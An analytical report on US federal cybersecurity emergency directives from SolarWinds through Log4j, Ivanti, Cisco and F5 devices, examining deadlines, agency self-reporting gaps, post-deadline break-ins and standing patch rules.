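After SolarWinds, President Biden signed an executive order in May 2021 that covered logging and the contract terms that stopped suppliers from sharing information about attacks. In August, OMB issued a four-level scale for agencies' logging, from "not effective" to "advanced". In December 2023, GAO was still recommending that agencies fully implement the logging requirements.

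Officials also told GAO that communication was slow. Agencies held information at different levels of classification, and staff passed it on by hand because their only shared channel was email. The DHS inspector general described the "frequent loss or delayed delivery of critical information" during CISA's response, according to FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023).

The same officials thought coordination between agencies and help from private companies had worked well. CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office, supported by the National Security Agency, ran a joint group for each incident, which met daily at first. Private companies helped these groups see how far the SolarWinds attack had spread and how many Exchange servers had been patched. About ten companies were formal partners in the Exchange response, a closer arrangement than in earlier incidents.

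### Seven months to evict an intruder

An agency can disconnect a server in one step and see that it has worked, but confirming that an intruder has been evicted is harder. If it misses a single account or hidden program, the intruder learns that someone is looking and may still have a way in.

CISA had published guidance on eviction by March 2021, when Wales told the Senate that rebuilding networks was only beginning. The binding instructions followed on 22 April, 130 days after the order to unplug. They applied only to networks where an intruder had gone beyond the back door, and CISA sent the detailed steps to the agencies concerned instead of publishing them with the directive. On 14 May CISA (2021) released a general version that other victims could use. Agencies had to find the intruder and determine how far they had got, then isolate the affected networks, remove the intruder and rebuild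 the systems. The deadline was 16 July, 215 days after the first order. An agency that couldn't meet it had to give CISA a plan with a completion date.

In June 2021 CISA reported that several agencies still had work to do under the SolarWinds order. By August, four agencies had finished the preparatory steps and had either evicted the attackers, with some departures from the guidance, or planned to do so. Another four had also finished those steps and, based on what they reported, did not have to go further. CISA was still reviewing the agencies' responses.

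GAO wrote in January 2022 that CISA's work had given "a degree of confidence" that the intruders had gone, but that they might still have undetected access. Probably no agency could have said more, because the reliability of a search that finds nothing depends on the quality of the logs and tools. In January 2026, more than five years after telling agencies to unplug Orion, CISA retired the SolarWinds order along with nine others (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*).

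### An order eight months after the first tainted update

The order of 13 December came too late to protect whatever the intruders had already copied from the nine compromised agencies. CISA could hardly have issued it much earlier, because the attack had gone unnoticed for a long time. A security firm found the first evidence in November, and the government learned of the campaign in early December.

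In a June 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) explained why its EINSTEIN sensors had missed the SolarWinds attack. EINSTEIN compared traffic at the edge of agency networks with known threats, and nobody yet knew what this one looked like. Once investigators had identified traces of the attack, CISA used EINSTEIN's traffic records to find agencies that might be victims. CISA said it knew of no technology for detecting abnormal network behaviour, in government or business, that would have caught the attack.

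The order probably did more good for agencies that had installed the back door but had not yet been broken into. The intruders had used it against fewer than 100 of some 18,000 exposed customers and could have gone on to others. GAO pointed out that they could have used their access for far more destructive purposes than spying. It is impossible to say how many break-ins the order prevented, because the intruders might have abandoned the back door anyway once they knew everyone was looking for it.

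A simple precaution could have stopped the attack before anyone knew about it. Wyden asked CISA whether a firewall blocking outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the malware. CISA agreed that it would, and said it had seen networks where such a firewall blocked the back door's connection attempts and no further intrusion followed. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion had no need to contact unknown servers.

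Wyden also asked why CISA had not ordered agencies to do this. CISA answered that dictating particular settings broadly would be impractical because agencies' needs differ. That is a reasonable objection to one rule for every government server, but a much weaker one to a rule for a single product. CISA had already written such rules for two products, in both cases after the break-ins. It had imposed such limits on Orion in January, and in March it had ordered agencies to put every Exchange server behind a firewall that blocked all traffic they had not expressly allowed.

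## The Log4j order, 2021–2022

In December 2021 CISA issued an emergency directive about Log4j, a component that software makers build into their own products. An organisation could run it in many systems without anyone there having heard of it. Orion and Exchange are products that administrators install themselves and know by name, so an agency ordered to disconnect or patch them knew what to look for.

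### A component inside thousands of products

Log4j is free, open-source code that programs written in the Java language use to keep a log of what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation. Since 1999 developers have built it into thousands of software packages, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). President Biden had ordered the board created to study major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case.

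The flaw came from a contributed feature that the volunteers accepted in July 2013, which let Log4j fetch data from elsewhere while it wrote a log entry. If the text contained a lookup instruction, Log4j carried out the instruction instead of simply recording it. An attacker could therefore type an instruction into any field that a program logged, such as a user name. Log4j would contact the server named in the instruction, load code from it and run that code on the victim's machine. The attack required neither a password nor a mistake by a user. NIST analysts gave the flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, the maximum severity score of 10.

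The Review Board concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers had no such reviewer. Log4j's developers thought automated testing would have missed it.

Vulnerable copies of Log4j were hard to find for several reasons. A company might buy a product that included another maker's component, which in turn contained Log4j, so Log4j would not appear in the company's list of installed programs. Common scanning methods often missed copies buried this deeply. Apache, like most open-source projects, doesn't know who uses its code, so it couldn't notify users directly. A website that contained no Java could still pass a visitor's text to a Java system behind it, and an administrator who checked only the web server would miss the machine at risk.

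Owners who found a copy of Log4j could not always fix it. Apache could correct Log4j, but the maker of each commercial product that contained it then had to add the corrected version and release an update.

### Attacks before the fix

An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache's volunteers began reviewing a fix on 29 November and worked on it in public, as open-source projects usually do. They tagged a trial version on 6 December. Three days later BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly redacted picture of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat. The Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this. Apache then learned of public reports that attacks had started, and rushed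 to release its corrected version on 10 December.

The time to exploit, counted from that release, was about −1 day. One technology company found activity from as early as 1 December but judged that it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Review Board examined classified information and industry data, and found no other use of the flaw before 9 December.

One company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after publication. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, saw 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Many came from security researchers looking for vulnerable machines to warn their owners or to measure the problem. Akamai, a similar company, assessed that about 57% of the activity in the first week came from known malicious sources. Attackers reached this speed without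 the AI agents of 2026 because the attack took little more than a line of text.

Defenders also had to patch Log4j more than once, because researchers examined the code more closely after the first disclosure and found more flaws, each of which required another version.

| Date in December 2021 | New flaw in Log4j 2 and the version that fixes it | What CISA did or required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original flaw; 2.15.0 | Added the flaw to the KEV list |
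| 13 | | Published a list of affected products |
| 14 | A second way to run code remotely; 2.16.0 | |
| 17 | | Issued Emergency Directive 22-02 |
| 18 | A way to make the program stop working; 2.17.0 | |
| 23 | | Repairs due |
| 28 | Remote code, if the attacker can change Log4j's settings; 2.17.1 | Reports due |

An agency that finished its Log4j repairs on 12 December had more to make two days later, and the last of the related flaws was disclosed on the day the agencies' reports were due. The directive's repair clause named only the original flaw, but CISA said it would add related ones to the KEV list as needed.

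### Six days to find and fix

The KEV listing gave agencies until 24 December to fix the flaw, under the standing system of repair deadlines that CISA had begun a month earlier. When the emergency directive appeared, Federal News Network pointed out that the listing contained little detail on what agencies had to do. CISA explained that it issued a second order because attackers were already using the flaw and many product makers had not yet released updates, so agencies needed to know which systems to deal with first and how to protect those they could not patch.

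CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02*, issued on Friday 17 December, set a deadline of 5 p.m. the following Thursday. Each agency first had to list every "solution stack" that accepted data from the internet, CISA's term for the whole set of connected hardware and software behind a service. For a website, that could include the web server, the databases, the storage and the system that checks users' identities.

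The agency then had to compare all the software in those stacks with CISA's public catalogue of affected products. CISA had opened the catalogue on 13 December with help from Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, and the Dutch national cyber security centre, and outside researchers kept adding to it. If a product was missing, the agency had to ask CISA to include it. Because the agencies shared one list of products that contained Log4j, each one didn't have to ask every vendor. The catalogue did not show which of those products an agency owned, and it was little help with software an agency had written itself.

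Agencies had to patch each affected product, apply one of CISA's listed mitigations or remove the product from their networks. They had to do this under emergency procedures instead of waiting for their usual maintenance dates. They also had to assume that intruders had already used the flaw and keep looking for signs of them, especially unusual outgoing connections. The basic attack works only if the victim's server contacts the attacker's, so some organisations protected themselves by blocking such connections. Senator Wyden had asked CISA about the same precaution after SolarWinds.

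By 28 December agencies had to report the maker, name and version of each affected application and what they had done about it. They also had to confirm that their internet addresses on file were up to date, which CISA needs for its external scans. For systems in the cloud, each agency had to keep its own inventory and get answers from the provider.

CISA later tightened its guidance in questions and answers dated 7 February 2022. Agencies had to install a patch at once if one existed, and the only other acceptable long-term fix was to remove the product. Mitigations were a stopgap for products that an agency could neither patch nor remove. CISA also advised against relying on ordinary scans. Agencies had to combine scans of networks and individual machines with a comparison of installed software against the catalogue, manual searches and tools that examine program code.

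The order covered only systems that took data from the internet, although CISA strongly recommended the same steps everywhere. Agencies also did not have to report Log4j version 1, which Apache had stopped supporting in August 2015 and which CISA treated as a second priority.

### Thousands fixed, out of an unknown total

Johnson reported that in early January 2022 CISA told the trade publication MeriTalk that all large agencies had submitted status reports and had "either patched or deployed alternate mitigations" for thousands of internet-connected assets. Later that week, according to Johnson, CISA clarified that agencies had made "significant progress" but that some large agencies were still working on their systems, particularly those for which no patch existed.

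On 10 January Eric Goldstein, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that agencies had fixed "thousands of vulnerable internet-connected assets". According to Federal News Network, he called the work the most dedicated effort he had seen but warned that small and medium-sized agencies might need extensive resources to finish.

CISA's figure came from the agencies' own reports, and CISA gave no total in these statements to compare it with. "Thousands" could be nearly all the vulnerable systems or a small part of them. CISA also did not separate patched systems from those with a temporary mitigation. It qualified its first statement, saying that agencies had dealt with "the majority" of the affected applications they had "identified".

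The second qualification matters more. Suppose an agency has 100 vulnerable systems, finds 90 and fixes every one. It can truthfully report that it fixed 100% of the systems it identified, and readers won't learn about the other ten. The share of all vulnerable systems fixed is the share found multiplied by the share of those fixed, and a self-report measures only the second number. A strict deadline can raise that number within days, but the share found depends mostly on how well the agency kept records in earlier years.

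An outside check suggests that the gap was real. Through a Department of Homeland Security programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws in government systems, CISA invited them to search for Log4j on the department's own networks. They found 17 vulnerable assets that the department had not identified. That is a small number for a department of that size, but CISA is part of the department, and few others could have been better informed about the order. The true number may also be higher, since the researchers could not prove that they had found everything.

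### What the Review Board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on 11 July 2022, after hearing from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to Log4j. At 2,080 working hours a year, that is about 16 people working full-time for a year. The Board did not name the department or report how many systems it repaired in that time, so the hours per repair can't be calculated. In general, responding to Log4j took staff away from other work, including fixing other flaws, and contributed to burnout.

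The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, or had good records of their systems and people ready to act on them. Israel's cyber agency credited its quick repairs partly to having the right people in place at critical infrastructure organisations. It had also combined scans with a detailed database of its systems and data from internet providers. These are the organisations' own explanations, and the Review Board did not compare repair times across organisations with good and bad inventories. The explanation is still plausible, because an organisation without an inventory had to build one before it could start repairs.

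Pressure worked on some organisations that CISA had no power to order. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue over careless handling of consumers' data, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against the Log4j vulnerability. The Review Board heard anecdotal reports that the warning led companies to do a good deal of repair work. Such threats can get a company to act, but it still has to find out which of its systems are affected.

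The Review Board had expected to find serious damage, but it knew of no significant attacks through Log4j, including on critical infrastructure, and found that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts had predicted. It acknowledged that this could prove little, because many organisations didn't record which flaw an attacker had used, reporting was largely voluntary, and no one kept a central record. Criminals did use the flaw, and one security company investigated several ransomware incidents that involved it between January and March 2022.

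Other cases came to light only later. In September 2022, US and allied agencies said in an advisory that Iranian hackers had used Log4j that February to get into a US aerospace company and a municipal government's network. The Review Board's favourable verdict was therefore based on what victims had found and reported by the summer of 2022, when at least one federal agency was still dealing with a break-in.

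### A break-in after the deadline

The main account of that break-in, CISA and the FBI's advisory *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022), does not name the agency. CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers use Log4Shell to mine crypto on federal computer system* (2022) reports, citing The Washington Post, that the agency was the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals of dismissals and other personnel decisions.

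The intruders entered in February 2022 through a server running VMware Horizon, software that lets staff use their office desktops remotely. The agency had not patched the Log4j flaw on the server, although repairs had been due on 23 December, 40 to 67 days before the break-in. In January, OODA Loop reported, Goldstein had said that CISA knew of no confirmed compromises of federal agencies and no Log4j attacks by state-backed groups. Both statements may have been true at the time.

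The intruders installed software to mine cryptocurrency on the agency's computers. They also stole passwords, reached the server that controls accounts across the network and set up hidden connections so that they could return. CISA and the FBI advised other organisations that had been slow to patch Horizon to assume their servers were compromised and to investigate before installing updates.

In April 2022, CISA found the break-in by reviewing past traffic records from EINSTEIN, the sensors that had missed the SolarWinds attack. This time investigators had already linked certain internet addresses to Log4j attacks on Horizon servers, and the agency's network had exchanged traffic with one of them. CISA's team began work at the agency in mid-June, about four months after the intruders got in, and finished in mid-July.

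On 8 April, CISA had closed the emergency directive and moved the remaining duties to the KEV directive, which still required agencies to install every available Log4j update. The emergency directive was to last until every agency with affected software had done everything required or until CISA ended it by other appropriate action. CISA did not say in its notice that every agency had finished, and the MSPB case shows why it would have been unwise to infer this from the closure.

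### How an agency could miss the server

Horizon was one of the easier places to find Log4j because it is a well-known commercial product. VMware had released updates for the flaw in December. CISA classified the intruders' initial access as an attack on a public-facing application, the kind of system the order prioritized. Sophos, a security company, saw a wave of attacks on vulnerable Horizon servers starting on 19 January. By February, an agency that knew it had a Horizon server had strong reason to repair it.

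Several explanations fit these facts. The agency may not have known that the server existed or was still running. It may have known about the server but not checked the product against CISA's catalogue. Or it may have known that the server was vulnerable but not repaired it, perhaps because a temporary protection had failed or nobody was free to do the work. The first two are failures to find the flaw, but the third is a failure to act, which a better inventory would not have prevented.

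The MSPB was a small agency with little spare management capacity. It had 235 authorised full-time posts in the 2022 fiscal year and no Senate-confirmed board members from March 2019 until 4 March 2022, according to the MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2022* (2023). Its general counsel was running the agency when the order arrived and when the intruders got in. The MSPB's *Annual Performance Report (APR) for Fiscal Year (FY) 2022* (2023) describes many of its older systems as close to the end of their useful lives. It also warns of the risk when someone leaves a critical post that only one person fills, and lists IT among its examples.

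A high scanning rate in the same report doesn't rule out the first explanation. The MSPB aimed to scan 75% of its equipment that year through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, the federal monitoring programme, and it reached 94%, with all of its equipment getting at least some scanning. The figure covers a fiscal year that ended in September 2022, after CISA's team had left, so it doesn't show which machines the scans covered in December 2021. The 75% target is more informative, because an agency could have met it while leaving out a quarter of its equipment.

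CISA had offered technical help to agencies that lacked the skills to comply. But an agency won't ask for help with a vulnerable server it doesn't know it has, so such an offer mostly helps agencies that have already found their vulnerable servers.

### Ingredient lists and the flaws that remain

The Review Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. Copies can survive because nobody has found them, a product's maker no longer updates it, or someone reinstalls an old version. The KEV directive requires federal agencies to fix the copies they know about, but it can't by itself reveal the others.

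A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components and the components inside those, is meant to solve part of this problem. An agency with an SBOM for everything it ran could search them for Log4j on the day a vulnerability was disclosed. Biden's executive order of May 2021 had already directed agencies to consider how to use SBOMs in government purchasing. In January 2022, Goldstein described them as one of the main ways to avoid another Log4j.

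The Review Board spoke to representatives of organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy of Log4j with them. Suppliers described the same fields in different ways, and buyers had few tools that could read the lists automatically. The lists also often lacked version numbers, a serious drawback because an agency needed to know whether a product contained Log4j 2.14 or 2.17. The Review Board recommended better tools and asked the government to explore a basic requirement for its software suppliers to disclose what their products contain.

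Even a perfect SBOM shows only which components a product contains. An agency still needs an inventory to know which affected products it runs and on which machines, and staff to make the repairs. SBOMs would have helped most with obscure products whose makers were slow to say whether they used Log4j. They would probably have done little for the MSPB, since VMware had released updates for the flaw in Horizon some weeks before the intruders arrived.

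## Orders to fix or unplug network devices, 2024–2026

Four of the six emergency directives that CISA issued between January 2024 and February 2026 concerned edge devices, the internet-facing equipment at the border of a network, such as firewalls and the gateways that staff log in to from home. Agencies buy and install these products by name, so they are much easier to find than copies of Log4j. Attackers can also find them easily by scanning the internet.

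CISA says edge devices appeal to attackers because of their "extensive reach into an organization's network" and their links to the systems that check users' identities, according to SANS, a security training company. Cisco, which makes many of these devices, told customers that an attacker with a foothold on one can move straight into the organisation and reroute or watch its traffic, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Makers usually ship edge devices as closed appliances, so customers often can't install the security software they use to monitor laptops and servers. An intruder on a firewall may therefore go unnoticed for months.

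In three of the four cases, attackers were already using the flaw when CISA issued its order.

| Equipment and directive | Issued | Main demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti gateways, 24-01 | 19 January 2024 | Block the attack with a settings file; check for intruders | 22 January |
| Ivanti gateways, first supplement | 31 January 2024 | Disconnect every gateway | 2 February |
| Cisco firewalls, 25-03 | 25 September 2025 | Send CISA copies of the devices' memory; update | 26 September |
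| F5 devices, 26-01 | 15 October 2025 | Update the main products | 22 October |
| Cisco SD-WAN, 26-03 | 25 February 2026 | List the systems, then update them | 26 and 27 February |

### Ivanti gateways

On 10 January 2024, Ivanti, a US software company, disclosed two flaws in its remote-access gateway, Connect Secure. One let an outsider skip the login check, and the other let an administrator run any command on the device, so together they gave an outsider full control. Ivanti had no patch ready, but it offered customers a settings file that blocked the attack in the meantime.

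CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024) gave agencies until the end of 22 January to load Ivanti's mitigation file, three days after the order and twelve after the flaws were disclosed. They then had to run an Ivanti tool that checked each gateway for signs of tampering. An agency that found any had to take the gateway off its network, copy its disk and search for further damage. Every agency had a week to send CISA a complete list of its gateways, and 48 hours to install each patch once Ivanti released it.

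CISA replaced part of this plan after twelve days. Duo, a maker of login-security software, reported that Ivanti was late with its patches and had found a third flaw that attackers were using. Some intruders had also found a way around the settings file, and some had removed enough traces to limit what the checking tool could detect. On 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every gateway by the end of Friday 2 February, whether or not it showed signs of an attack.

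To reconnect a gateway, an agency had to reset it to its factory state, install a supported software version and replace the certificates, keys and passwords it had held. The agency also had to assume that intruders had compromised the network accounts linked to the gateway. By 1 March it had to reset the passwords of on-premises accounts twice and cancel the digital tickets that keep users logged in.

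Ivanti disclosed another flaw on 8 February, and CISA gave agencies that had already reconnected their gateways until 12 February to install another update. CISA also warned, in guidance it last revised on 4 March, that a skilled intruder might plant code that survives a factory reset and lies dormant for any length of time. CISA's procedure for reconnecting a gateway relied on a factory reset, so an agency could follow every instruction and still not know whether its gateway was clean. CISA let agencies keep using the product but told them that doing so carried significant risk.

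### Two break-ins inside Homeland Security

In March 2024 CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited Ivanti products that it used itself, and that it had taken two systems offline. One was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants had used to send the government details of their security. In June CISA told the plants that an intruder had been in the system from 23 to 26 January and had installed a web shell on its Ivanti gateway. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but could not rule out that they had seen some.

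CISA's deadline for loading the settings file passed the night before the break-in began. Either CISA missed its own deadline on this gateway, or it loaded the file in time and the intruder got past the protection. CISA's warning on 31 January makes the second explanation plausible.

In June 2025, an intruder used stolen login credentials to breach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) through Citrix remote-access software. FEMA, like CISA, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov, citing internal documents, dated the entry to 22 June. It also reported that the intruder took data on employees of FEMA and of Customs and Border Protection, although the department had first said that no sensitive data had left its networks.

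On 29 August the Secretary of Homeland Security dismissed FEMA's chief information officer, its chief information security officer and 22 other technology staff. The department accused them of leaving known critical flaws unfixed and of failing to require a second proof of identity at login across the agency. CISA cannot dismiss staff in this way. The Secretary could because FEMA is part of the department, but could not have dismissed Treasury staff.

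The stolen credentials are documented, but the use of an unpatched flaw is only suspected. The suspected flaw, nicknamed CitrixBleed 2, let outsiders read fragments of a Citrix gateway's memory, which could include the tokens that keep users logged in. Citrix released a patch on 17 June, five days before the break-in. CISA added the flaw to the KEV list on 10 July and gave agencies one day to fix it, so the deadline fell 19 days after the break-in.

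If the intruder logged in with a stolen password, a patch would not have kept them out, but a second proof of identity might have. If they used the flaw to steal a token, a second proof might not have helped, because the token belongs to someone who has already logged in. To prevent that theft, FEMA would have had to patch within five days, well before CISA required it.

### One day for Cisco firewalls

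On 25 September 2025 Cisco released patches for three flaws in its firewalls, two of which attackers were already using, according to Axios' *U.S. agencies ordered to patch Cisco devices amid hacking spree* (2025). Government agencies had first asked Cisco to help investigate the intrusions in May, so exploitation therefore began about four months or more before the patches. Two unnamed US officials told Cybersecurity Dive that the hackers had compromised several federal agencies, and one said they had breached at least ten organisations worldwide.

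The attackers could also alter the read-only memory that holds the startup code for Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) firewalls. Their changes survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco linked the campaign to ArcaneDoor, a spying operation it first described in 2024.

CISA's *ED 25-03*, issued the same day, required agencies to find all their ASA firewalls and devices in Cisco's related Firepower line. They had to copy the working memory of each internet-facing ASA hardware appliance and upload it to CISA by 11:59 p.m. on Friday. If the analysis showed a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall at once but leave it switched on. If not, it had to install Cisco's update that night, or permanently disconnect the firewall by 30 September if Cisco was ending support for the model by then. Agencies had to submit a list of every device by 2 October.

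A US official told reporters that CISA knew of hundreds of potentially vulnerable Cisco devices across the government. At the rate Verizon's figures imply, with half of the remaining devices fixed every 43 days, agencies would have fixed fewer than 2% of them in a day.

Requiring memory copies improved on the SolarWinds order, under which agencies searched their own systems and CISA mostly relied on their reports. CISA could now examine the evidence itself. But it required copies only from internet-facing ASA hardware. Agencies running Firepower Threat Defense, Cisco's newer firewall software, only had to update it. CISA noted that Firepower devices check their start-up code and would detect the tampering found on the ASA.

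### "Patched" firewalls that were still vulnerable

On 12 November, 47 days after the deadline, CISA announced that agencies had marked some firewalls as "patched" even though they were running vulnerable software versions. Attackers were exploiting those versions inside federal agencies, according to The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices amid ‘active exploitation’*. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had seen attackers scanning or exploiting 12 internet addresses used by federal agencies and 11 used by state and local governments. The researchers did not say how many of the attacks succeeded.

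CISA did not say how many devices agencies had misreported. TechRadar's *CISA warns exploited Cisco flaws are a serious risk, so patch now* gives a figure of more than 32,000 vulnerable devices, but this appears to count devices across the whole internet. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) suggests the misreporting was an honest mistake, because it describes "multiple organizations that believed they had applied the necessary updates" but had not updated to the minimum safe version.

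Administrators can easily mistake a vulnerable firewall for a patched one, because Cisco maintains several branches of its firewall software at once, and each branch has its own first safe release. When Cisco fixed a related problem in 2026, the first safe release was 9.16.4.92 on one branch and 9.20.4.30 on another. A firewall updated from 9.20.4.10 to 9.20.4.20 would have a higher version number than the safe release on the older branch but would still be vulnerable. SecurityWeek reported that some agencies could not find the right software, so CISA published a list of minimum versions.

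After Log4j, an agency's report could be too favourable because it left out systems that nobody had found. With the Cisco firewalls, an agency could also update a device it had found to a version that was still vulnerable. Suppose an agency has 100 firewalls, finds 90 and updates them all, but only 72 get a safe version. It can report in good faith that it has patched every firewall it found, although 28 of the 100 are still open to attack.

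CISA found the errors by analysing the agencies' own data, which evidently included enough detail about each device to show that "patched" was wrong. Reports stating only whether the work was finished would have hidden the problem. CISA made its announcement 41 days after the reports were due. A program that compared each reported version with Cisco's list of safe ones could in principle have flagged the errors on the day the reports arrived.

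### An intruder who outlasted the patch

Installing the right software version did not keep attackers out of at least one federal agency. In April 2026 CISA disclosed that attackers had broken into an unnamed agency's Firepower device and installed a back door called FIRESTARTER before the September 2025 order. The Record reported that they used it to return in March 2026 without needing the original flaws. They also had a second program that opened remote-access sessions without a valid login, and they used inactive accounts that had not been deleted.

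CISA found the break-in because its monitoring programme picked up suspicious connections from the device. Its investigators then found the back door during a forensic examination.

Cisco (2026) explained that the September update did not remove FIRESTARTER because the back door sat in the base operating system, underneath the firewall software. An ordinary restart did not remove it either, but cutting the power did. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that agencies had to finish checking and updating their devices by 24 April, one day after the new order, and hard-reset them by 30 April. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, told its providers that a hard reset meant physically unplugging the power supply.

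Cisco instead strongly recommended erasing the device and reinstalling its software. It listed pulling the power cord as a stopgap but did not recommend it, because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk and the firewall may not start properly again. CISA also warned organisations not to unplug a device until CISA told them to, because unplugging it erases the evidence in its memory.

The earlier order had treated Firepower devices as less exposed to hidden tampering than ASA hardware, but the attackers had found another place to hide on them. The April order therefore required every agency to go back and check, including those that had completed all the earlier updates.

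### F5 devices and Cisco SD-WAN

The F5 order of October 2025 was the only one of the four issued without a reported attack on customers. F5, a US company, makes BIG-IP devices, which distribute and filter traffic to websites and other services. State-backed hackers had broken into F5 and copied part of the BIG-IP source code and information about vulnerabilities, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). CISA was concerned that the source code could help the hackers attack F5's customers.

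The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients soon afterwards that F5 had found no evidence of attackers exploiting the flaws. CISA's *ED 26-01* (2025) gave agencies a week to update F5's main products. As far as anyone knew, agencies had a chance to finish before the first attack, as they had with Microsoft's second round of Exchange patches in April 2021.

The updates fixed only the flaws that F5 knew about. The hackers could search the stolen code for others, and AI models that find flaws in source code make that search easier.

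The fourth order, in February 2026, covered Cisco's SD-WAN products, which let an organisation manage the connections between its offices from one place. The main flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* explained that it could let an outsider gain administrative access without logging in. An attacker with that access could interfere with the network at many offices. Hackers were already exploiting SD-WAN systems on federal networks, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to water utilities.

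CISA issued the order on a Wednesday. Agencies had to send CISA a first list of their systems by 11:59 p.m. on Thursday and install Cisco's updates by 5 p.m. on Friday, MeriTalk (2026) reported. That gave them a day longer to update than the September order had. They also had to collect forensic evidence and look for intruders. Two weeks later, on 11 March, CISA (2026) added more required actions and another report.

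The SD-WAN order appears to be the last new emergency directive before December 2026. CISA still sets short deadlines, as it did for the PHP flaws that October (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026), but apparently under its standing rules. An emergency directive is still useful when CISA wants agencies to do more than patch, such as copy a device's memory or perform a hard reset.

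### Removing old devices before the next emergency

In February 2026, shortly before the SD-WAN order, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 to leave attackers with fewer targets. The directive requires agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support and so no longer patch. It defines edge devices broadly, including routers, switches and wireless access points, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

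Agencies must act in stages, according to Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices*. They had three months to list their unsupported devices. They have 12 months to remove those already past support when the directive appeared, 18 months to replace any others they identify, and 24 months to set up a process for continually finding more. They must immediately update any supported device running outdated software. By December 2026 only the three-month deadline had passed, so it is too early to judge the results.

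The long timetable is realistic. Obsolete equipment was one reason agencies took two years to carry out the 2016 directive on network devices. Agencies need time to budget for a new firewall, buy it, test it and move a working network onto it. CISA maintains a list of unsupported devices, so agencies don't each have to look up support dates for every model.

The directive would not have prevented the Ivanti or SD-WAN emergencies, because the makers still supported those products and attackers found the flaws first. It would have helped more with the Cisco firewalls. In September 2025 agencies had five days to disconnect models that were losing support, and had to report to CISA any they kept because an important operation depended on them. An agency that had already replaced those models would have had fewer firewalls to examine that Friday. A current list of edge devices also saves time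 in any emergency, including a zero-day in a supported product.

Agencies will have to keep replacing devices as manufacturers stop supporting them. In September 2025 CISA let agencies keep ASA firewalls that were supported until 31 August 2026, provided they updated them by the night of Friday 26 September. That support has now ended, so agencies that rushed to patch those firewalls have to replace them.

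## Standing repair deadlines for federal agencies, 2015–2025

Emergency directives cover a handful of flaws a year. Agencies fix most other flaws under standing deadlines, which the Department of Homeland Security first set in 2015. CISA shortened them in 2019 and added deadlines in 2021 for machines its scans can't reach.

| Directive | Issued | Flaws covered | Time allowed | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
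| 15-01 | 21 May 2015 | Critical flaws that DHS scans find on internet-facing systems | 30 days | Weekly scan report |
| 19-02 | 29 April 2019 | Critical and high-severity flaws that the same scans find | 15 days for critical, 30 for high | First detection |
| 22-01 | 3 November 2021 | Flaws on the KEV list, on any agency system | Two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021 | Listing |

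The first directive, DHS's *BOD 15-01*, built on scans the department was already running. Each week, DHS sent every agency a "Cyber Hygiene report" on the flaws it could detect from the internet. Agencies had 30 days from the report to fix any flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. An agency that needed longer had to explain in writing what was delaying the repair and when it would finish. A flaw dropped out of the report once the scanner could no longer detect it, so DHS didn't have to rely on agencies to confirm their own repairs.

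### Four years under the 30-day rule

The best evidence on this rule comes from GAO's 2020 audit. GAO picked five directives with requirements that still applied in December 2018 and randomly selected twelve agencies from those that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in 2017. It then compared the agencies' documents with the directives' requirements. The spending threshold excluded small agencies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, so the sample provides little evidence of how well they complied. GAO also analysed DHS's scan data, which cover the whole government.

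| Year starting 21 May | Critical flaws fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Mean days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws (69%) in time. The means are far above the medians because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time.

DHS told Congress that agencies had sped up repairs partly because the directive set clear expectations and timelines, which no earlier rule had done for critical flaws. That is plausible, but the data begin on the day of the directive, so they don't cover how quickly agencies fixed flaws before it. The slow first-year figures may also include old flaws that agencies were fixing for the first time.

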